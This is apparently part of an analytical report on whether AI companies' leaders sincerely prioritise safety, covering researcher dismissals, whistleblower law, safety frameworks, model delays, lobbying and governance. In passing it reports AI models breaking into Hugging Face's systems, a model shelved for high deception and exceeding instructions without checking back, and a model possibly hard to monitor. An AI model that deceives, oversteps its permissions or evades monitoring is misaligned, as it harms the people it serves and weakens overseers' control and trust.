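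Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but two of its current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Hubinger, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Paddo, a software blogger, concludes that Amodei and Jacob never disagreed about the facts, because Amodei at the same time published a plan to keep building.

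On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that AI companies had a start-up mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were also due to testify (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

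In their testimony, the companies did not attack the witnesses. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked for the probability of a catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know. She added that even 1% would be unacceptable, and that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control. Menin called the reply "flippant at best". SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, according to Chen.

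Amodei's friendly response to Coxon did Anthropic little harm. More than 100 million people had seen the posts, and attacking a 27-year-old who had given up his shares would have looked terrible. Hubinger's comment was more damaging, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and he had just told investors that it lacked a plan for its most serious problem. That he felt free to write it is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders tolerate dissent. But Coxon wanted the company to behave differently, and its immediate response was to agree with him and carry on as before, as the constraint view predicts.

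### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dispute with Korbak, Balesni and Wang began with an audit. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes for the safety team. METR published its findings in late August, and news broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

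OpenAI accuses the three of a breach of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it needs a high degree of trust to do its work. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quoted OpenAI calling the investigation "thorough". OpenAI has not said publicly what the alleged misconduct was.

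The researchers describe the reasons like this:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.
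- Balesni wrote that the company had fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

In their joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be hard to monitor. Balesni's job had included working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and they wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access.

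Either account could be true. An employee who reads an executive's messages without good reason has done something serious, and so has an auditor's contact who sends material outside the agreed terms. Neither side has said which messages Wang opened, if any, or what Korbak sent. A company may have to stay quiet about such details, because publishing an accusation risks a defamation suit and could reveal the information it was trying to protect.

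But a company that wanted to remove awkward employees would probably also cite a breach of confidentiality. Safety researchers handle sensitive material every day, and a determined investigator could find a broken rule in many of their records. The accusation is therefore weak evidence that the dismissals were fair. Dismissals of other OpenAI employees who did the same thing but had raised no safety concerns would be better evidence.

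Korbak said he learned of his dismissal at a meeting with the head of safety, after which a guard walked him out. Her involvement makes it harder to describe the dismissal as a conflict between business executives and safety staff. She may have found the evidence convincing, but she reports to the research department, so her presence is not an independent check.

OpenAI could let an outsider settle much of this without publishing anything. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could ask METR whether Korbak exceeded the agreed terms and inspect the records of Wang's email access. OpenAI could also give all three employees its reasons in writing.

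Others may now keep quiet, as the researchers predict, whichever side is right. Wang argued that remaining staff will take the dismissals as a warning against raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. Employees who don't know which act got a colleague fired can't be sure how to avoid the same outcome, so their safest course is to tell auditors as little as possible. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, not disclosing them could make METR's next investigation harder.

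Robinson left at about the same time, but he resigned voluntarily and explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic. The essay provides evidence about OpenAI's safety practices but little about how the company treats someone who objects and wants to stay.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for employees who object. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of a critical safety incident.

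These employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

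SB 53 would probably have done little to protect the employees who objected in 2026. Coxon trained models and did not assess their dangers, so the act probably does not cover him. It probably does cover Korbak and Balesni, but it does not list METR or newspapers as recipients for concerns. They would need to show that they had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or another listed recipient, and that this contributed to their dismissal.

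Other laws protect more people but cover fewer kinds of complaint. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Federal rules forbid contracts that stop people from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's agreements broke those rules. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Once a company sells shares to the public, another law protects employees who report fraud against shareholders.

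The European Union protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Its whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up reporting channels, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. People who go public keep this protection if official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive, too, is limited to reports of lawbreaking.

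This leaves conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose a large company that never promised a minimum testing period cuts a model's testing from four weeks to two. A safety researcher who tells a newspaper has reported nothing illegal and can lose their job. If the company's published framework had promised four weeks, the researcher could report the cut to the attorney general as a breach, because SB 53 penalises large companies that violate their own frameworks.

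Legal protection is also limited for employees who disclose confidential technical details. Federal law lets an employee give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not let the employee share the secret with a journalist or an independent scientist, who might be better able to judge whether the model is dangerous.

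Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would protect employees who report substantial dangers to public safety as well as crimes. In October 2026, Izaguirre described Congress as inactive on AI regulation. New York's council is considering giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking laws. The sums might be too small to persuade anyone to come forward. Even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, while Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement.

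### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

SB 53 ties legal duties to a company's own framework, so vague wording in the framework also weakens the protection of employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how specific the promises in these frameworks are. It compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria and quoting the passage that supported each score.

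Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores reflect a demanding standard and a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best of its peers would reach 75%. Governance determines who hears an employee's objection. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. An employee at such a company may have to complain to the same managers who overruled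 them, and will struggle to show that anyone broke a rule.

Some promises are more specific. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Three months earlier, one of its co-founders had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such clauses.

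Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, and a company can publish an excellent reporting policy and still punish people who use it. But an employee can cite a written promise in an argument with a manager or in court.

### Secrecy and retaliation

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, and criminals can use a published account of a safeguard's weaknesses to get around it. Staff may also discuss risks less honestly if they expect their comments to be leaked to the press. Even a company whose leaders care about preventing harm would therefore dismiss some leakers.

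Asking what a restriction protects helps in judging these cases. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements protected its reputation, and they are the strongest evidence here against any company's leaders. Google's treatment of Gebru's paper is also hard to justify as protecting confidential information. The 2026 dismissals are much less clear, because OpenAI says confidential information was at stake and nobody outside the company has seen the evidence. Observers who already distrusted Altman after 2024 have reason to doubt the company's account, but their doubt comes from its earlier conduct, and the new case adds little.

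A company's reaction to flattering leaks would also help show why it enforces its confidentiality rules. Employees sometimes hint at an impressive unreleased model, which can reveal the company's plans but also excite investors. If managers overlook those hints and dismiss people only for embarrassing disclosures, they are using the rules to control criticism.

Publicised cases probably turn out worse than the average one, but nobody outside the companies knows how often a manager listens to an objection and delays the product. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports employees make to the state under SB 53. The summary will leave out concerns that companies settled internally, so outsiders still won't know how often objections succeed unless companies publish their own figures.

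## Costs that leaders accept, and costs they resist

Outsiders seldom learn who won an argument inside an AI company, but they can often see that the company held a model back, and sometimes they can estimate what the company lost and gained by doing so.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to stay true to its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision.

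### Models that companies held back

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

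The cancellation caused OpenAI a real but limited loss. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Its customers therefore already had something new to buy, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so even a company indifferent to harm might have wanted to fix it before selling it.

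*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so the timing was convenient too. But OpenAI confirmed the delay only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Many customers might never have noticed the deception, so an indifferent company could have released the model and patched it later. The delay is fair evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI.

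OpenAI had already paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited concern about the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does, so it is harder to fake than a short pause.

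However, almost any company would tighten its controls after its models had broken into another company's computers. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, when Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival developers, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could serve the existing ones.

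Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence, because nothing was wrong with the product. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could use its hacking skills to find flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting such flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before it released a model of the same class, with extra safeguards, in June.

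The company also gained from restricting the model. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and early access pleased some valuable corporate customers. A company indifferent to harm might have tried something similar, but it would have had to make most of its customers wait while competitors developed their own models.

Some interruptions came from the US government rather than the companies. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, describes this as a "White House shutdown" of a company that had begun the year by publishing a 19,000-word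 warning.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in what is probably the costliest refusal on record. It put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The publicity brought Anthropic many new users, but the company could hardly have counted on that when it defied the US government. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about those two uses, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a danger that only their own researchers could see.

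### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several measures at once:

- Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.
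- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.
- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

News reports sometimes confused the six-week delay in pretraining with the pause on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The pause on releases has no fixed end, so it could cost more than the delay that made the headlines.

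Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week standstill if its closest rival kept going. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn. Anthropic therefore lost less by waiting. Waiting when competition eases is also consistent with how a sincere but constrained company would act.

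Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay caused the rise, it was hardly a costly signal, but the rise may have had another cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Also, when Amodei made the decision, he couldn't have known how the market would react.

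The staff transfer is harder to explain as publicity. Nolan reported that the first group, mostly from the teams that train and run the models, would do safety and security work indefinitely. The second group, he reported, included several senior leaders. Anthropic's competitors would gladly hire such people to build products. Outsiders could check this commitment in a year by asking how many of the transferred staff had returned to their previous work.

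Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, the commenter suggested, in which case it would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose such a trick. A more reliable check could come from the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, who could find out whether the company had reserved chips for a November run and what it used them for instead.

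### How much time the delay buys

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to protect anyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, although Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

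The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while the big training run waits, and the model that starts training in January will benefit from them. If the delay barely slows the company's progress, Anthropic also loses little of its technical lead, though the delay may still postpone sales of the next model.

The 14-day wait received less attention but could matter more. Lifland's median estimate is that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effects accumulate because the wait applies to every new model. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence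 by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
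| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

These figures depend on a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. The AI Futures Project also wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks. But even if the estimate were ten times higher, the effect of the pretraining delay would be under a month.

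Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had understood Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he thought 85 was closer. METR's evaluation of Anthropic gives him some support. ABC News reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as at the old pace.

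Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted on its own. The constraint view predicts this, but an executive indifferent to AI's harms might also ask for a law he did not expect to pass. Anthropic's actions if Congress takes up the proposal will therefore be better evidence of his motives than the proposal itself.

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" also makes his motives harder to judge. He writes that responsible practices help Anthropic to recruit, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which practice attracted them, which makes those companies more interested in it. If he is right, caution spreads because it benefits the companies that practise it. The industry could become safer as a result, but it could also become impossible to tell which companies meant well, because the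 more a company benefits from caution, the less its caution shows about its motives.

### Launches after short tests

Some companies have refused to wait even a few weeks. In 2024, OpenAI's testers had about a week to assess GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before a launch date executives had already chosen, The Washington Post reported. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

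The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. This is partly convincing, because computers can repeat known tests quickly, but less so for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

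These cases count against the executives because caution would have required so little of them. OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users by 2025, would have survived an extra month of testing. Competition may explain the hurry, but it is hard to believe a company's promise to stop in an emergency if it can't accept a one-month delay in ordinary circumstances.

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 that July without one. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, but a delay suggests that reporting was a low priority, because writing up completed tests is one of the easiest things a developer can do for safety.

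### Safety frameworks that loosened

A safety framework doesn't require a company to give anything up until one of its models reaches a threshold set in the framework. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before any of their models came close to a threshold. Both companies have since relaxed important parts of their frameworks.

| Company | Rule in 2023 | Later rule | Company's reason |
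|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if models become more capable than its safeguards can handle | From February 2026, delay only if it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Stopping alone would not help while less careful rivals continued |
| OpenAI | Release no model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards | From April 2025, release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Clearer rules that focus on whether safeguards work |
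| OpenAI | No exception for what rivals do | From April 2025, may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Rules should reflect changes in the overall risk |

Anthropic's change in 2026 was the larger retreat. Its old policy required it to stop if it could not make a model safe, whatever its rivals were doing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards, and to match or exceed its competitors' efforts.

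Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing that it had competitors and that some were less careful. Its leaders had more than two years to benefit from the promise's appeal to customers, recruits and legislators, and they avoided most of the burden of keeping it. They may still have made it sincerely, expecting governments to set common rules by the time it began to bind.

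A smaller change in May 2025 looks worse in one respect. Anthropic's framework required stronger protection against theft for models above a certain level of danger. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under those rules, Anthropic narrowed the requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold the model. The company may have concluded that nobody could yet meet the wider standard. If so, it changed the rule rather than delay the release, as the old rule would have required.

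OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework gave its leaders more discretion by replacing a fixed limit on the remaining risk with a judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, as one of the framework's main dangers, and said it would handle this through its rules for users and its model's behaviour. OpenAI can relax a requirement in response to rivals' conduct only if it confirms that the risks have changed, says publicly that it is relaxing the requirement, and judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

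This exception turns the constraint view into a written rule. Stating it openly is more candid than making an absolute promise that the company would quietly abandon, but the exception also allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else.

Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as Astra approached the "Critical" threshold. The company launched GPT-6 Astra the following month and has since rated it Critical for hacking. The timing gives reason to suspect that OpenAI was weakening its rules, but the rewrite may also have made them stricter, because the breach had exposed dangers during testing that the old framework barely covered. OpenAI added monitoring and paused some training at the same time, which a company that only wanted to weaken its rules would not have done.

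Frameworks should change over time, because researchers in 2023 could not foresee how models would develop. The direction and timing of a change are therefore better guides to motives than the fact that a company made one. A company accepts a cost when it tightens a rule before the rule restricts it, and refuses one when it loosens a rule just as the restriction starts to take effect. The difference would be much easier to see if an independent body had to approve any loosening.

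### What companies asked of lawmakers

Few companies say they oppose all regulation, so their record on particular bills is better evidence of their position than their general statements. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Later that month, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew. Time then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk", a category with heavy legal duties. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

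His change of mind could be honest, since an agency that took a year to approve each model would do real damage. But OpenAI's support for licensing was strongest when no licensing bill was close to passing.

In 2025, the European Commission invited companies to sign a voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing made compliance simpler, so it required little sacrifice. Meta's refusal is more informative because the company gave up that convenience to avoid the code's requirements, which it said went beyond the act.

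California's SB 1047 was a harder test. The 2024 bill would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted some of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had asked him to sign it, in some cases against their employers' wishes.

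SB 53, which replaced it in 2025, is less demanding. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which the leading companies had already promised to do in some form. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad, but Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support after Governor Kathy Hochul changed it to resemble SB 53.

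Companies thus supported these laws most readily when the laws required what they were already doing. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected large companies to behave this way. Anthropic still deserves more credit than its rivals, because it came closer to supporting the stricter bill and endorsed the weaker one while its passage was in doubt.

### State laws and a federal override

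Leaders are most sharply divided over preemption, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for some form of it in March 2025. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, without federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

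A single national rule is a legitimate aim, since fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow and small companies would find the expense harder to bear than large ones. Overriding state laws without replacing them is harder to defend. A company that objected only to the variety of state laws would insist on a federal standard in their place.

Lotz reported that Amodei now accepts a federal law only if it is "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. He also wants the government to be able to block both a model's release and a company's internal training. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. These positions would expose Anthropic to costs that no voluntary policy does. A company seeking regulatory capture would more likely want a single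 federal rule that it helped to write, and protection from lawsuits in return for obeying it.

But publishing an essay doesn't commit anyone to lobby for a particular bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If he expects lawmakers to be that slow, he can propose strict rules without expecting to have to follow them soon. His opposition to the proposed 2025 ban is stronger evidence, because the vote was weeks away and most of the industry wanted it to pass.

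### Lobbying and election money

In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much of Meta's lobbying concerned other matters, such as children's use of social media, so the figures are not a direct comparison of the companies' lobbying on AI.

Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's campaign groups, is a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. The group says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta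 separately planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group and its allies hoped to raise between $50 million and $75 million. Even $75 million would have been well under half of the $190 million from Leading the Future and Meta. Despite the larger sum, industry-backed groups did poorly in November's elections.

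Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI's safety staff had no say in it. But he is one of the company's most senior leaders, and he gave a large sum to help defeat a candidate whose law, the RAISE Act, would make developers publish safety plans. He could sincerely believe that state laws do more harm than good. The constraint view explains his donation least well, since the act would also bind OpenAI's large rivals.

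Anthropic's $20 million donation was small for a company that raised $81 billion from its stock market debut nine months later. The political damage was greater, because the donation put Anthropic in open conflict with an administration that opposed state regulation and was also a major customer. Self-interest could still have played a part, since stricter rules might suit a company that already spends heavily on safety, and helping to elect friendly legislators gives any company influence over the laws they write.

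### Who can overrule the shareholders

A leader who wants to put safety before profit needs the power to do so. Directors of an ordinary company who repeatedly gave up revenue could expect investors to try to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. Directors can use these duties to justify a costly delay, but the public has no right to demand one, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests.

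Anthropic has added two further protections, which Fortune described in October 2026 when the company filed to sell its shares to the public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders can lose even if they all agree.

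The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this control. The pledge reduces what they would personally gain from a rushed launch, but a founder with shares worth $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. Their control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement makes it equally easy for Anthropic's leaders to accept losses and to ignore criticism. It protects the public only if the founders stay committed or the trustees are willing to replace directors who are not committed. The trust's power does not expire, but it can be amended, so its strength depends on who can amend it. The trustees are not known to have stopped a launch.

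OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, from tight limits on profit to a more conventional structure. Until October 2025, a non-profit controlled its business and investors' returns were capped. A restructuring that month removed the cap and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. The foundation still appoints the business's directors and can remove them. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

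That duty is stricter on paper than the balancing that public benefit law requires. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation's directors would mostly have to overrule themselves.

OpenAI's history shows that formal control of a company can mean little in practice. In November 2023, the non-profit's board used its clear legal right to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Although the dispute was not simply about safety, a board that wanted to stop a profitable model would face the same pressure from staff and investors. Anthropic's trustees might face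 that pressure too, now that its employees own shares they can sell on a stock exchange.

Founders of platform companies have had similar freedom for much longer. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. Zuckerberg has used this power to spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints. No shareholder could have stopped him from accepting a similar loss to make Meta's products safer.

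## Why leaders' public statements differ from private work

Company leaders' public statements can differ from what the company knows or does in three ways. Leaders can describe a product as safer than the company's own research suggests, warn of a disaster while acting as if they do not expect one, or fail to tell the public about safety work that would reflect well on them.

The first gap is the hardest to reconcile with the sincerity view. People who want to prevent a harm have little reason to hide it from those who could avoid it, such as the parents of a 13-year-old. A false reassurance protects sales, but only while the research stays private.

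The second gap is usually public. Altman signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, and a year later OpenAI gave its testers about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. The constraint view can explain this without assuming that anyone lied.

The third gap can be evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) disclosed that the company had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and had kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot and got no publicity for doing so at the time. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep such work quiet. One is security, and another is that announcing that a model is too dangerous to release shows competitors what is now possible.

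### What Meta knew about young users

Meta is the best-documented case of the first gap, because former employees and courts have made so many of its internal papers public. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages to Congress and The Wall Street Journal. A slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. That May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably quite small.

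Meta replied that the slide referred to girls who already had body image problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it. These are fair corrections to some of the headlines, but they don't explain why parents had to learn about the remaining issue, body image, from a leak.

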